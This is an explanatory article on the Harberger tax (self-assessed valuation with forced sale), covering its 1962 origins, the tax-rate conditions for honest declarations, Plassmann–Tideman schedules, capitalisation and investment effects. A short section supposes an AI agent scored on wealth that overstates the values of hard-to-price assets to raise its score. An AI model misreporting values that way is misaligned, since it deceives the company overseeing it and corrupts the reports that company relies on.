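# Self-assessed valuation with forced sale as an incentive to declare honest asset values

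## What is self-assessed valuation with forced sale, and where did the idea come from?

Self-assessed valuation with forced sale is a way to value property without relying on an official valuer. The owner of an asset declares its value, pays tax on that figure, and must sell the asset to anyone who offers that price. Economists first proposed it for land and buildings, and later for assets such as radio spectrum and internet domain names. The best-known version is the Harberger tax, named after the American economist Arnold Harberger, who proposed the idea at a conference on Latin American tax reform in 1962. It is also called the common ownership self-assessed tax, or COST.

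The scheme has three rules:

- The owner declares a value for the asset, and a public register records it. This figure is the declared value (p).
- In each period, usually a year, the owner pays a fixed share of the declared value in tax. The share is the tax rate (τ).
- The owner must sell at the declared value to any buyer who offers it. This duty is the forced sale.

The tax gives the owner a reason to declare a low value, and the forced sale gives her a reason to declare a high one. The designer hopes that these incentives balance at her reservation price (v), the lowest price she would willingly accept. Most of the theory treats the reservation price as the asset's true value.

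### One asset through a year

In this example, the owner of a printing workshop would not willingly sell it for less than $100,000. The tax rate is 5 percent, and she pays the year's tax when she declares the workshop's value. The table shows her gain or loss over the year, compared with keeping the workshop and paying no tax.

| Declared value | No buyer comes | A buyer comes who would pay up to $120,000 | A buyer comes who would pay up to $160,000 |
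|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | −$3,000 | −$43,000 | −$43,000 |
| $100,000 | −$5,000 | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| $150,000 | −$7,500 | −$7,500 | +$42,500 |

If the owner declares $60,000, she saves $2,000 in tax, and she keeps that saving if nobody buys the workshop that year. But anyone, including a dealer who only wants to resell it, can force her to sell it for that price. She would then lose a workshop worth $40,000 more to her than she was paid.

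If she declares $150,000, she pays $2,500 more in tax than if she declared the true value. She also loses the sale to the buyer who would pay $120,000, even though the workshop is worth more to him than to her. She gains from declaring the higher value only if someone is willing to pay it.

If she declares $100,000, she pays $5,000 in tax for the year whether or not the workshop is sold. A forced sale brings her exactly what the workshop is worth to her, so she doesn't mind whether a buyer appears. But whether honesty is her best choice still depends on how the tax rate compares with the sale probability (q), the chance that a buyer takes the asset at the declared value within the year.

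### Three prices for the same workshop

A tax assessor normally values a property by looking at recent sales of similar ones. This works well enough for goods that trade all the time. In *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner and Weyl (2016) argue that other goods are difficult because they are idiosyncratic. They are hard to compare with anything else, so buyers and sellers take a long time to agree on a price, if they agree at all. Posner and Weyl class artworks as very hard to trade, houses as fairly hard, and pork bellies and ball bearings as easy. It might make sense for a family heirloom to change hands only once in several generations. Its assessor has no recent sales to use, and the person who knows most about its value is the owner, who has a financial interest in the valuation.

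An owner's honest answer also depends on which value the assessor wants. The market price is what buyers would pay for the asset today. The reservation price is the least its particular owner would accept, and it can include things that no buyer would pay for. The price on a company's books is usually what the company paid, less an allowance for wear. Suppose the workshop's owner bought it for $70,000 twelve years ago and now carries it on her books at $30,000. A similar workshop nearby sold for $90,000 last spring, but she will not take less than $100,000 because her customers know the address.

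Property tax law generally requires a valuation close to the market price. An owner facing a forced sale is concerned with the reservation price, below which they would regret losing the asset. The gap between the two prices is small when replacements are easy to buy. Few people would refuse the market price for a ball bearing, for example, when they could buy another the same afternoon. For a unique asset the gap may be large, and no outsider can readily check it. The tax also lowers the market price, because buyers offer less for an asset on which they expect to pay tax every year. Economists call this fall in price capitalisation.

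### Harberger's proposal in Santiago

The conference met in Santiago, Chile, from 5 to 14 December 1962, under a joint tax programme of the Organization of American States, the Inter-American Development Bank and CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America. Forty-four tax experts took part and another 25 observed. CEPAL's *Informe provisional de la Conferencia sobre Política Fiscal* (1963) contains the participants' common conclusions and summary minutes of the debates. The participants agreed that most Latin American governments could raise much more revenue, that the wealthy escaped much of the tax on income and gains from property, and that most countries taxed land and buildings on completely outdated assessments.

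Property taxes brought in very little as a result. *Land Taxation and Economic Development* (Lindholm, 1965) reported that they supplied at most 3 to 5 percent of government revenue in South America in 1962, while they made up about one-sixth of all taxes in the United States. Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist who had advised several governments on taxation, told the conference that assessed values in Latin America came to less than 1 percent of market values, but the minutes give no source for this sweeping figure. He added that British assessments stood at 10 to 30 percent of market value, and that assessments in some American states bore no relation to current prices even though those states had plenty of experts. He thought better experts would not solve the problem, because owners would press for low valuations wherever the tax administration was open to corruption, and even a good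 valuation would be out of date within a few years.

Harberger, then at the University of Chicago, devoted most of his paper to taxes on luxury goods and on income from capital, with only a short passage on valuation. In *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, the version published with the conference proceedings, Harberger (1965) called the economist's answer to the assessment problem "simple and essentially foolproof". Owners would publicly declare their own values and would have to sell to any bidder willing to pay "say, 20 percent more than the declared value". He claimed that the scheme would be self-enforcing, leave no room for corruption and cost almost nothing to run.

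The original proposal and the minutes of his presentation both include a margin of 20 percent, which he offered as an illustration. Later accounts usually leave the margin out and have the owner selling at the declared value, but it changes how low an owner can safely declare. The workshop's owner could declare about $83,300 and still receive $100,000 from any buyer who forced a sale. A cautious owner can therefore understate by one-sixth at no risk. This does little harm to a tax office, because if every owner understates by the same proportion, a slightly higher tax rate recovers the money and each owner pays the same tax as before.

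The margin also helped Harberger answer lawyers, who he said objected strongly to making people sell against their will. He replied that an owner who had declared the price at which she would sell could hardly complain about receiving 20 percent more. This argument holds only if the declared price was her true reservation price. An owner who had declared less to save tax would have grounds to complain, though she perhaps wouldn't deserve much sympathy.

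The idea met resistance in the Santiago discussion, though it later became famous. Víctor Urquidi, an adviser to Mexico's finance ministry, called the compulsory sale unworkable and preferred the Mexican practice of requiring a bank's valuation, certified before a notary. Félix Dardón, Guatemala's deputy finance minister, accepted self-assessment but not the forced sale. Rodrigo Núñez of Panama said that he had recommended Harberger's method at home, but that his government had chosen a tax on land area instead.

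Richard Goode of the Brookings Institution made the most detailed criticism. He said that compulsory sale raised a constitutional problem, and that people with early knowledge of a new road could buy up land along the route at the old declared values. He also argued that the only potential buyers for very large estates might be in the owner's social circle, where social pressure would discourage them from bidding. Kaldor answered that investors would probably form a group to bid if the profit were large enough.

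Kaldor also proposed that an owner who received a bid 20 percent above her declared value could keep the property by raising the declaration above the bid, for instance by 25 percent. He worried that owners with a special attachment to their property might otherwise overstate its value for fear of losing it, and he thought the change would meet Goode's objections. The conference's conclusions adopted a similar version. The owner could revalue up to the amount of the offer, and the unsuccessful bidder would receive a reward, possibly the extra tax from the first year. With that reward, an unsuccessful bid for the workshop at $20,000 above its declared value would earn the bidder $1,000.

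The amendment removes most of the risk of understating a property's value. An owner can declare a low figure, wait for someone to challenge it, and then only have to start paying tax on a higher one. Harberger recognized this problem and replied that penalties that let an owner keep the property could defeat the purpose, although he would not object to them if they were high enough to deter understatement.

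CEPAL recorded no agreement on the scheme as a whole. Some participants thought self-assessment might be better than even a well-run official valuation, while others would have used it only until tax offices had learned to value property properly. Another suggestion was to give the tax authorities the right to buy at the declared value, as some countries had already done in their land reforms. That form is much older than the conference. The Danish Crown could buy ships' cargoes at their declared value under the Sound Dues tolls, and the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen proposed something similar for land early in the twentieth century. Self-assessment also predated the Santiago conference, and Kaldor remarked that British public finance circles had been discussing it for fifty years.

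### From accurate tax rolls to better use of assets

More than half a century later, *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) named the scheme the Harberger tax and recast it as a reform of ownership. Under ordinary property law, as the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell explains, an owner can refuse every offer until she gets one she likes. Posner and Weyl regard this right of refusal as a small monopoly and want to weaken it.

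They complain about the holdout, an owner who refuses a price above her reservation price in the hope of getting more. Suppose the workshop's owner guesses that someone will pay $140,000 and asks for that. A buyer who would have paid up to $120,000 goes away, although any price between $100,000 and $120,000 would have left them both better off. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure guarantees a sale in every case where the buyer values the asset more, if buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both, and the seller is free to refuse.

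One solution is to abolish private ownership and have the government auction leases at regular intervals. Each lease goes to whoever values the asset most, but tenants have less reason to look after it. Posner and Weyl give the example of a tenant who pays to paint her apartment. This makes it worth more to rival bidders, so she must bid more to stay. Private owners keep the benefit of their improvements, but they can hold out for a higher price. The Harberger tax is meant as a compromise between the two systems. It gives owners a reason to name lower prices, so that more assets move to people who value them more, while leaving owners most of the return on what they invest. Posner and Weyl suggest an annual rate of 5 to 10 percent for most assets. Their 2018 book *Radical Markets* brought the proposal to a much wider audience.

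They describe Harberger's aim as raising revenue, which fits the setting of his proposal but is a little narrow, because he also claimed that his scheme would encourage owners to put each property to its most productive use. He saw this as an extra benefit of an accurate tax roll, whereas Posner and Weyl see it as the main reason to have the tax. The difference matters when judging Kaldor's amendment. A tax office might accept it, since the declared value still rises whenever a serious bid comes in, but it would not suit anyone who wants assets to change hands, because it restores the owner's power to refuse a sale.

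Neither purpose requires an exactly truthful declaration. Harberger's margin allowed modest understatement. Posner and Weyl set the tax rate low enough to protect investment, and accept that owners will then declare somewhat more than their reservation price. In *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, a blog post announcing the working paper, Posner gave the example of a homeowner who would not dare to declare a value of 1 cent, because someone would buy the house at that price. He claimed that valuations would be honest only to the extent that the need to encourage investment allowed.

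### A check on reported wealth

A third use would need the declaration itself to be true. Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of a portfolio or a small business and scores the agent on the wealth it builds up. Cash is easy to count, but an unusual building or a stake in a private firm is much harder to value. If the agent supplies those values, it can raise its score by overstating them, without having earned anything. Making the agent sell at whatever value it reports looks like an easy safeguard.

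A taxpayer gains by understating an asset's value, and the forced sale makes that risky. But an agent that the company scores on wealth gains by overstating, and the forced sale doesn't deter this because a high declared value keeps buyers away. Of the three rules, only the tax makes overstating costly, so honest reporting depends on whether the tax is enough.

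## When is the true value the owner's best declaration?

For an ordinary taxpayer, the true value is the best declaration only if the tax rate equals the chance that a buyer would pay at least that value within the tax period. If the owner of the printing workshop pays 5 percent a year, declaring her true value of $100,000 is best only if there is also a 5 percent chance each year that someone would pay $100,000 or more. If that chance is higher, she gains by declaring more, and if it is lower, she gains by declaring less.

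### The owner's calculation

The owner knows her reservation price v, but she doesn't know what the next buyer will be willing to pay. She does have some idea of how the sale probability depends on her declared value p. Economists write this as q(p), and it falls as p rises because fewer buyers will pay a higher price. If she cares only about her average result, she chooses p to maximise:

q(p) × p + (1 − q(p)) × v − τp

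The owner receives her declared price p if a buyer comes, keeps an asset worth v to her if nobody does, and pays a tax of τp either way.

Suppose she raises her declared value by one dollar. She receives an extra dollar if the asset sells, which is worth q dollars on average, and she pays τ dollars more in tax. She also becomes slightly less likely to sell, and each lost sale costs her the difference between p and v. At p = v that difference is zero, so she gains by declaring slightly more than her true value if q(v) is larger than τ, and slightly less if it is smaller. She has no reason to change her declaration from v only when q(v) = τ.

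The same reasoning gives the size of her misstatement. At her best declaration,

p − v = (q(p) − τ) / s(p)

where s(p) is the fall in the sale probability for each extra dollar she declares. She misstates more when the tax rate is further from the sale probability, and also when buyers respond less to the price.

All this assumes that an owner who keeps the asset gains only its true value to her. An agent that earns credit for the declared value of what it keeps would need a higher tax rate to declare honestly.

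### The owner as a trader in her own asset

*Ownership of the Means of Production* (Weyl and Zhang, 2016) offers a simpler way to see the result. It treats the owner as a trader in her own asset. In each period, she sells an average share q of it to buyers. By paying the tax, she in effect buys a share τ of it from the state. Both trades take place at her declared price.

When τ is below q, the owner sells more than she buys, so she wants a high price and overstates her value. She understates it when τ is above q, because she then buys more than she sells. When the two shares are equal, her purchases cancel out her sales, and she gains nothing by moving the price away from her true value. Weyl and Zhang call this the net trade property.

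Their proof starts by rearranging the owner's expected payoff:

(p − v)(q(p) − τ) + (1 − τ)v

Her declaration affects only the product at the start. That product is zero if she declares v, so she will never choose a declaration that makes it negative. Suppose the tax rate τ equals the sale probability at her true value. She then loses money by declaring anything other than v. If she declares more, the sale probability drops below τ, and she is on balance buying at a price above what the asset is worth to her. If she declares less, the probability rises above τ, and she is on balance selling at a price below what it is worth to her.

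Suppose the tax rate is lower than the sale probability at v. Declaring less than v would make a sale even more likely, and the owner would sell at a loss. She therefore declares more than v, though never so much that the sale probability falls below the tax rate. If the tax rate is higher than the sale probability at v, the opposite holds. This is true for any pattern of buyers, as long as a higher price never attracts more of them.

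The condition also gives a tax authority a rough test that needs no valuations. The authority can compare the tax rate with the share of assets sold each year. If the tax rate is 5 percent and 8 percent of workshops change hands at their declared values each year, workshop owners are overstating on average. If only 1 percent change hands, they are understating. Under Taiwan's land tax, only the government could force a sale and it seldom did, so owners understated their values, as the condition predicts. The test is much less useful for a single asset, because a building that sells once in 30 years provides too few sales to estimate its sale probability.

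### An example with numbers

Suppose an owner values an asset at 120. One buyer arrives each period, and his value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. He would pay a price p with probability 1 − p/200, so he would pay 120 with probability 40 percent. The owner's best declaration is 160 − 100τ.

| Tax rate | Best declaration | Sale probability | Expected payoff from best declaration | Expected payoff from declaring 120 |
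|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 20% | 128 | 120 |
| 5% | 155 | 22.5% | 120.1 | 114 |
| 40% | 120 | 40% | 72 | 72 |
| 80% | 80 | 60% | 32 | 24 |

With no tax, the owner behaves like any seller who can name her price. She declares 160 and has a 20 percent chance of selling for 40 more than the asset is worth to her. At a tax rate of 80 percent, she declares 80. This saves her 32 in tax compared with an honest declaration, but it raises the probability of a sale to 60 percent, and a sale would now lose her 40. Her expected loss from a sale is 24, so on average she is 8 better off than if she had declared honestly.

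The tax also changes the sale probability, so the authority can't just set the rate to the share of assets that sold before the tax. Without a tax, this asset sells 20 percent of the time. A 20 percent tax would lower the owner's declaration to 140 and raise the sale probability to 30 percent. A 30 percent tax would lower the declaration to 130 and raise the probability to 35 percent. If the authority kept adjusting the rate to match the latest sale probability, the rate would approach 40 percent, where the declaration is honest.

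These rates are far higher than anyone proposes for a real tax, because the example assumes a new buyer every period. If a buyer appears in only one year out of ten, the honest rate falls to 4 percent, which looks more realistic, but the owner's declaration becomes ten times as sensitive to the rate. She declares 110 at 5 percent, 80 at 8 percent, and 60, half the true value, at 10 percent. Posner and Weyl's suggested range of 5 to 10 percent includes all three rates. The authority therefore has to set the rate very precisely for an asset with few buyers.

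The owner also loses little by declaring a slightly wrong value. In the original example with a 40 percent tax, declaring 110 or 130 costs her 0.5 on average, less than half a percent of the asset's value. If a buyer appears in one year out of ten and the tax is 4 percent, the same mistake costs 0.05. The right tax rate makes honesty the best choice, but an owner who finds it tedious to work out her exact reservation price has little reason to do so.

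### Why one rate cannot suit every owner

Three owners value their assets at 60, 120 and 180, and all face the same buyers, whose values range from 0 to 200. A buyer would pay the owners' values with probabilities of 70, 40 and 10 percent, so each owner needs a different tax rate for the true value to be the best declaration.

Suppose the authority charges all of them 40 percent. The owner whose asset is worth 120 truthfully declares 120, but the owner whose asset is worth 60 declares 90, and the owner whose asset is worth 180 declares 150. The declarations add up to 360, the correct total, even though two of the three are wrong. That might satisfy a tax office that cares mainly about revenue, but it wouldn't help anyone who needed to know what a particular asset was worth.

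The errors also leave assets with the wrong people. A buyer who values the third asset at 160 can take it from an owner who values it at 180, while a buyer who would pay 80 for the first asset can't buy it, although its owner would accept 60. *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) makes the same point about any fixed rate, which will be too high for some owners and too low for others. If the authority raises the rate above the level at which an owner declares honestly, she sells too often, and the tax starts to worsen how assets are used.

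The honest rate also depends on the sale rule, which may differ between owners of similar assets. Suppose ten buyers like the one in the example arrive in the same period. If the asset goes to any buyer who offers the declared value, someone will almost certainly pay 120, and the honest rate is above 99 percent. Weyl and Zhang (2016) also consider an auction in which the declared value is only the minimum price. The owner's declaration then affects what she receives only when exactly one buyer is willing to pay it, because two or more would bid the price higher. With ten buyers, the chance of that is about 4 percent, so the honest rate is also about 4 percent. The rate falls towards zero as more buyers join the auction.

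### When buyers keep coming

The basic calculation covers a single period, after which the owner has either sold the asset or kept it for good. Real owners face the same choice every year. Weyl and Zhang therefore built a model in which a new buyer arrives each period. The owner names a price and pays tax on it immediately. If the buyer accepts, he becomes the owner and the seller leaves the market. If he refuses, he leaves, and the owner uses the asset for another period before facing a new buyer.

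The value v now covers future ownership as well as current use. An owner who doesn't sell gets the use of the asset for one period, plus the value of owning it at the start of the next. That future value includes the chance of selling later, minus the tax she will have to pay until then. Her reservation price is the value of one period's use plus the discounted future value. A buyer makes the same calculation, since he will be the next owner.

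With v defined this way, the net trade property holds as before. An owner is honest if the tax rate equals the share of arriving buyers who would get more use out of the asset than she does. She overstates if that share is larger than the tax rate and understates if it is smaller. Weyl and Zhang need fairly mild assumptions for this. The value of using the asset must have an upper limit and change smoothly over time, and people who value it highly today must be more likely to value it highly tomorrow. To prove that the model has only one equilibrium, they also assume that an owner's use value never rises, but their simulations gave similar results without that assumption.

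Finding one tax rate that works is even harder in the repeated model. An owner usually buys an asset when it is especially useful to her, then gradually loses interest. At first few buyers value it more than she does, so only a low rate would lead her to declare its true value. Years later many buyers do, and the rate would have to be high. Under a constant rate, she may understate the value at first, later declare it accurately, and eventually overstate it, with no change in her personal honesty.

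How much this matters depends on how owners lose interest. Weyl and Zhang ran simulations in which, without a tax, 5 percent of assets changed hands each year, roughly the rate at which American manufacturing plants change owners. In one version, owners' use values declined gradually. Most owners then had fairly similar values, so a single rate gave most of them roughly the right incentive. In the other version, an owner's use value could suddenly fall to zero, as a family's might when it decides to move house. An efficient tax would then charge close to 100 percent to owners who no longer wanted the asset and much less to everyone else, and no constant rate comes near that.

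Weyl and Zhang recommend a tax below the honest rate. In the version of their model with gradual decline, a tax of about 7 percent put assets to their best use, but the best overall rate was 3.5 percent because the tax also discourages investment. The first small reduction in an owner's asking price unblocks the most valuable sales. As her price approaches the true value, the sales still blocked are between people who value the asset almost equally, so unblocking them gains little. Their rule of thumb is to set the tax at half the rate at which similar assets already change hands, which comes to 2.5 percent in the simulations. Most owners would then overstate their values, as they would under Posner and Weyl's proposal, and Weyl and Zhang call the tax "difficult to use as an instrument for value revelation".

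### A tax schedule instead of a single rate

Even if different declarations need different rates, taxing each whole declaration at the estimated probability of a sale at that price would not make the owner declare honestly. The tax would be q(p) × p, which is exactly what she expects to receive from buyers, so the two cancel and leave her with (1 − q(p)) × v. She would do best by making a sale impossible. In the example, she would declare 200, pay no tax, and keep the asset. Weyl and Zhang warn more generally that owners who know their declarations affect the rate have a further reason to distort them.

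The economists Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman found a way round the problem. Plassmann and Tideman (2008), in *Accurate Valuation in the Absence of Markets*, were interested in property so unusual that no market price could stand in for the owner's own valuation. One use they had in mind was compensating people for damaged or destroyed property. Their mechanism uses a tax schedule, which works rather like income tax brackets. The rate at each declared value applies only to the next dollar. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, set out the rule, which in the notation used here is:

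T′(p) = q(p)

T(p) is the total tax on a declared value of p. At every p, the extra tax on one more declared dollar, T′(p), equals the probability of a sale at p.

For the buyer whose value lies between 0 and 200, adding up the tax on each dollar gives a total tax of T(p) = p − p²/400 on a declaration of p. An owner who values her asset at 120 and declares 120 pays 84 in tax. Her expected payoff is 36, because she has 120 before tax whether or not the asset sells. If she declares 160, her tax rises to 96 and her expected payoff falls to 32. If she declares 80, her tax falls to 64, but a buyer is more likely to take the asset and would pay less than it is worth to her, so her expected payoff is again 32. The same schedule also makes honesty best for the owners who value their assets at 60 and 180, and the authority doesn't need to know which owner has which value.

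A tax of 84 on an asset worth 120 is very large, partly because the example has a buyer in every period. With a buyer in one period out of ten, the tax would be 8.4, or 7 percent of the asset's value. The authority could also refund every owner the same fixed sum, whatever she declared. A fixed refund doesn't change the tax on each additional dollar declared, so it doesn't affect the incentive to declare honestly. Without a refund, an owner who declares zero pays nothing, which is the starting point Plassmann and Tideman suggest.

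The schedule makes more people honest than a flat rate chosen for one known owner, but it gives that owner a weaker reason to be accurate. In the example, the owner whose value is 120 would lose 4 by misstating it by 40 under the schedule, compared with 8 under a flat 40 percent tax.

### Why the schedule works for cautious owners

So far the owner has cared only about her average result. Many owners are risk-averse, meaning that they would accept a somewhat lower average in return for more certainty. DeSantis and colleagues set out the proof that the schedule works for them as well. Let U be the satisfaction the owner gets from a given amount of wealth. A risk-averse owner gains less from each extra dollar as she becomes richer. When the schedule is in place, the effect of a small increase in p on her expected satisfaction is:

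q′(p) × [U(p − T) − U(v − T)] + q(p)(1 − q(p)) × [U′(p − T) − U′(v − T)]

Here q′(p), which is negative, is the change in the sale probability for each extra dollar, and U′ is the satisfaction from one more dollar of wealth.

If she declares more than v, she is better off when the asset sells, and raising the price further makes a sale less likely. It also gives her an extra dollar only when she is already richer and needs it less, while the tax takes money from her whether or not the asset sells. Both parts of the expression are negative, so she should lower her declaration. If she declares less than v, both parts are positive and she should raise it. Her satisfaction is therefore highest at p = v.

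This resembles a familiar result about insurance. The declared value acts as a payout if the owner loses her asset, and the tax is a fair premium because the tax on each extra dollar of payout equals the chance that she will collect it. A cautious person offered a fair premium insures the full loss and no more, so a cautious owner declares v, the full loss here.

Risk aversion also helps under a flat tax. Any declaration other than v is a gamble, so when the rate is wrong, a risk-averse owner declares a value closer to v than an owner who cares only about her average payoff. But she still misstates the value in the same direction.

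### What the tax authority must know

Plassmann and Tideman's mechanism requires the authority to know the sale probability at every price an owner might reasonably declare, but nobody has to observe the property's value. In *Marginal Cost Pricing and Eminent Domain*, a review of ways to value property that governments want to take, Plassmann and Tideman (2011) explain that such mechanisms differ mainly in what they assume the government and the owners know. All of them work by making the owner bear the cost of both overstating and understating the value.

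For ordinary flats in a large city, an authority could probably estimate the sale probabilities from past sales. For an unusual building or a stake in a private firm, it would need to know how many buyers might come forward and how much each would pay. An official who knew that would already have a good idea of the market price. The owner's declaration would still add information, since only she knows how far her reservation price differs from the market price, but the authority would have had to do much of a valuer's work first.

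With the same information, the authority could keep a flat tax and correct the declarations itself. Under the 40 percent tax in the example, it could work out that an owner who declares 90 must value her asset at 60. But unlike the schedule, this correction depends on knowing how cautious she is and would stop working if she expected to be taxed on the corrected figure.

Small errors in the authority's estimates can cause large errors in the declarations. Suppose buyers' values go up to 200, but the authority believes they go up to 240. It then taxes each extra declared dollar too heavily, and the owner who values her asset at 120 declares about 103. If the authority instead believes that buyers' values stop at 160, she declares 160, as she would with no tax, because the last few dollars she declares are almost untaxed even though a buyer might well pay them.

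The schedule can fail even if the authority has its figures right, because the owner compares the tax with the chance of a sale as she sees it. DeSantis and colleagues note that the government must either estimate the probability accurately or at least convince owners that it can. An owner who thinks nobody would want her unusual building will understate its value, whatever the official statistics show.

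Alternatively, the authority can itself create the risk of a sale. In *A Property Taxation Mechanism with Self‐Assessment*, Gstach (2009) has the authority announce that it will buy some properties at random at their declared values, under conditions that depend on the overall distribution of declarations. He proves that the scheme has a single equilibrium, in which every owner declares the market value and the authority buys nothing. The scheme should suit a town of similar houses better than a unique asset, because it relies on comparing declarations and aims at the market value rather than the owner's reservation price.

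Another difficulty is that an owner's probability of sale can depend on what her neighbours declare, because a developer who needs several plots will buy only if their combined price is low enough. DeSantis and colleagues extend the schedule by making each owner's tax depend on her neighbours' declarations too. Honesty is still the best choice for an owner who takes those declarations as given, but neighbours can now gain by cooperating.

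Suppose two owners each value their plots at 120, and a developer's value for the pair is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400. If both are honest, each pays 66 in tax and has an expected payoff of 54. If one declares 160 instead, her expected payoff falls by 2, but her neighbour's tax falls by 12 because a sale is less likely. If both declare 160, each has an expected payoff of 64. Either could then do slightly better by declaring 120, so keeping both declarations at 160 depends on trust. But neighbours talk to each other, and DeSantis and colleagues point out that people in experiments often cooperate more than theory predicts. In their own laboratory tests, the schedule discouraged holdouts less than the theory predicts.

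## What does a truthful declaration measure, and how does the tax change it?

An honest owner declares the lowest price she would accept for her asset. Under a Harberger tax, that price reflects the tax she would pay if she kept it. A higher tax rate therefore lowers her honest declaration, even if the asset has not changed.

### The same asset at different tax rates

Suppose an asset brings in 10 a year forever, and its owner could earn 5 percent a year on money invested elsewhere. Without a tax, she would want at least 200 for it, because 200 invested at 5 percent also brings in 10 a year. With an annual tax of 2.5 percent of the declared value, declaring 200 would cost her 5 and leave her only 5, so she would sell for less. Her reservation price falls to about 133. At that value she pays 3.33 in tax and keeps 6.67, which is what 133 would earn elsewhere.

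Tideman and Mecherikunnel (2021), in *Optimal Taxation of Assets*, derive the general formula. Let y be the yearly income before tax and ρ the discount rate, here the 5 percent she could earn elsewhere. The asset's value V is its income after tax, divided by the discount rate:

V = (y − τV) / ρ, which gives V = y / (τ + ρ)

The tax lowers the value exactly as a higher discount rate would.

| Tax rate | Honest declaration | Tax each year | Present value of all future tax |
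|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 167 | 1.67 | 33 |
| 2.5% | 133 | 3.33 | 67 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 10% | 67 | 6.67 | 133 |

The formula assumes the owner pays the tax continuously. For a charge paid once a year, a similar formula in *Depreciating Licenses* by Weyl and Zhang gives 200, 136 and 103 at rates of 0, 2.5 and 5 percent.

The asset produces 10 a year in every row, but the state's share of its value grows with the tax rate. At 5 percent the state has half, which agrees with an estimate Posner and Weyl cite. Someone who buys the asset after the tax begins loses nothing, because she pays only 100. The loss falls on whoever owned it when the government announced the tax.

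Two honest owners of identical assets will therefore report different wealth if they face different tax rates. This would happen under Posner and Weyl's own proposal, which sets a rate of about 1 percent for easily traded assets that need a lot of upkeep, and much higher rates for assets that are hard to trade and need little. An owner could honestly declare 167 for one asset and 67 for another, although each brings in 10 a year. If the government raised the tax from 2.5 to 5 percent, honest declarations for assets like these would fall by a quarter, and they would start falling as soon as owners expected the change.

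An official could try to recover the untaxed value by multiplying the declaration by (τ + ρ)/ρ. If the tax rate and the owner's discount rate are both 5 percent, this correctly turns 100 back into 200. But the official has to know the discount rate, and if he assumes 4 percent, he gets 225. The correction also assumes a steady income that never ends. It would be much too large for a machine that will be scrapped in three years, because its owner has little future tax to pay.

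The authority could instead raise the declaration by paying a fixed refund each year to whoever owns the asset. With a 5 percent tax and a refund of 10, an honest owner declares 200, and the refund cancels her tax. The right to the refund has to pass to the buyer, because if she kept it after selling, her reservation price would stay at 100. To set the refund at 10, the authority must already have guessed that the asset would be worth 200 untaxed. If it guesses 100 and refunds 5, she honestly declares 150. At these rates, her declaration is always halfway between the untaxed value and the official guess.

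### Different rules produce different honest answers

Plassmann and Tideman (2019) show more generally, in *Revelation Mechanisms and Allocative Efficiency*, that a revelation mechanism, a rule that gives people a reason to reveal what they privately know, affects how much an owner values her asset. Different mechanisms can therefore lead her to reveal different valuations, all of them truthful. Suppose an insurer asked the owner in the example how much would compensate her for losing the asset in a world without the tax. She would honestly answer 200, and she would also honestly declare 100 to a tax authority that charged her 5 percent a year.

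The risk of a forced sale can also change how much an owner values her property. In *Ownership of the Means of Production*, Weyl and Zhang consider improvements that are useful only to the present owner, such as workshop shelves built to fit her own tools. She benefits from them only if she keeps the workshop, so if the probability of a sale is q, she will spend up to 1 − q dollars for each dollar of benefit. If that probability rises from 5 to 20 percent, the most she will spend falls from 95 cents to 80. Weyl and Zhang consider this efficient, because a sale would waste the shelves. They also expect people to become less attached to possessions that they could lose at any time. An owner's reservation price may then fall partly because the tax has given her less reason to adapt the property to her own needs.

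The right valuation depends on its purpose. Plassmann and Tideman argue that self-assessment with compulsory sale is the only known mechanism that gives efficient incentives to move property to the people who value it most. The taxed value suits that purpose because a buyer would also have to pay the tax and accounts for it in his offer. It is less suitable for measuring wealth, since a drop from 200 to 100 could mean either a higher tax rate or an asset that earns half as much.

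### Why owners invest less

The tax can also make the asset itself worse, because owners have less reason to improve it. Suppose the owner of the printing workshop is thinking of replacing the roof, which would make the building more valuable to her and to every potential buyer. Let η be the value she adds and c(η) what it costs her. For each dollar of added value, she can declare one dollar more without reducing the chance of a sale. She gains that dollar whether she sells the workshop or keeps it, but she pays τ dollars more in tax. In Weyl and Zhang's one-period model, she therefore invests until

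c′(η) = 1 − τ

where c′(η) is the cost of adding one more dollar of value. Society would benefit from any improvement that costs less than it adds, so the efficient stopping point is c′(η) = 1. Under a 5 percent tax, she turns down anything that costs more than 95 cents per dollar of value. This holds whether or not her declaration is honest.

In an example from Posner and Weyl, an asset that will last one year is worth $100,000, and its owner could spend $75,000 to raise its value to $200,000. A 30 percent tax would take $30,000 of the increase, leaving her $70,000, which is less than the improvement costs, so she would not make it. With a 10 percent tax, she would keep $90,000 and would make the improvement.

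The effect is much stronger for investments that take years to pay off. If an owner plants an orchard that will bear fruit in ten years, buyers will pay more for the land as soon as the trees are in the ground. If she keeps her declaration in line with the land's value, she must raise it immediately, and she will pay the extra tax eleven times by the first harvest. Weyl and Zhang show that an owner keeps a share (1 − τ)^(t+1) of a benefit that arrives t years later, before the usual discounting for the wait.

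| When the benefit arrives | Share kept at 2.5% tax | Share kept at 5% tax | Share kept at 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| In 10 years | 76% | 57% | 31% |
| In 20 years | 59% | 34% | 11% |

Capitalisation also lowers the value of improvements to the asset. An improvement that brings in 1 a year for ever is worth 20 to an untaxed owner but only 10 to one who pays a 5 percent tax, so she won't spend more than 10 on it. The official's correction for capitalisation can't recover the lost investment. If the owner never replaced the leaking roof, the official would learn only the untaxed value of the workshop with that roof. A fixed refund doesn't help either, because it doesn't grow when she improves the building.

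Plassmann and Tideman (2019) propose two changes to the standard scheme that keep the full incentive to invest and raise as much public revenue as can be raised efficiently. Weyl and Zhang consider a subsidy for investments that the government can observe, equal to the tax rate times the value that officials expect the investment to add. If they expect a new roof to add $10,000 to the workshop, the owner receives $500 under a 5 percent tax. The subsidy fully cancels the distortion if officials predict each investment's value exactly, and it helps less as their predictions get worse. But it brings back some of the official valuation that self-assessment was meant to replace.

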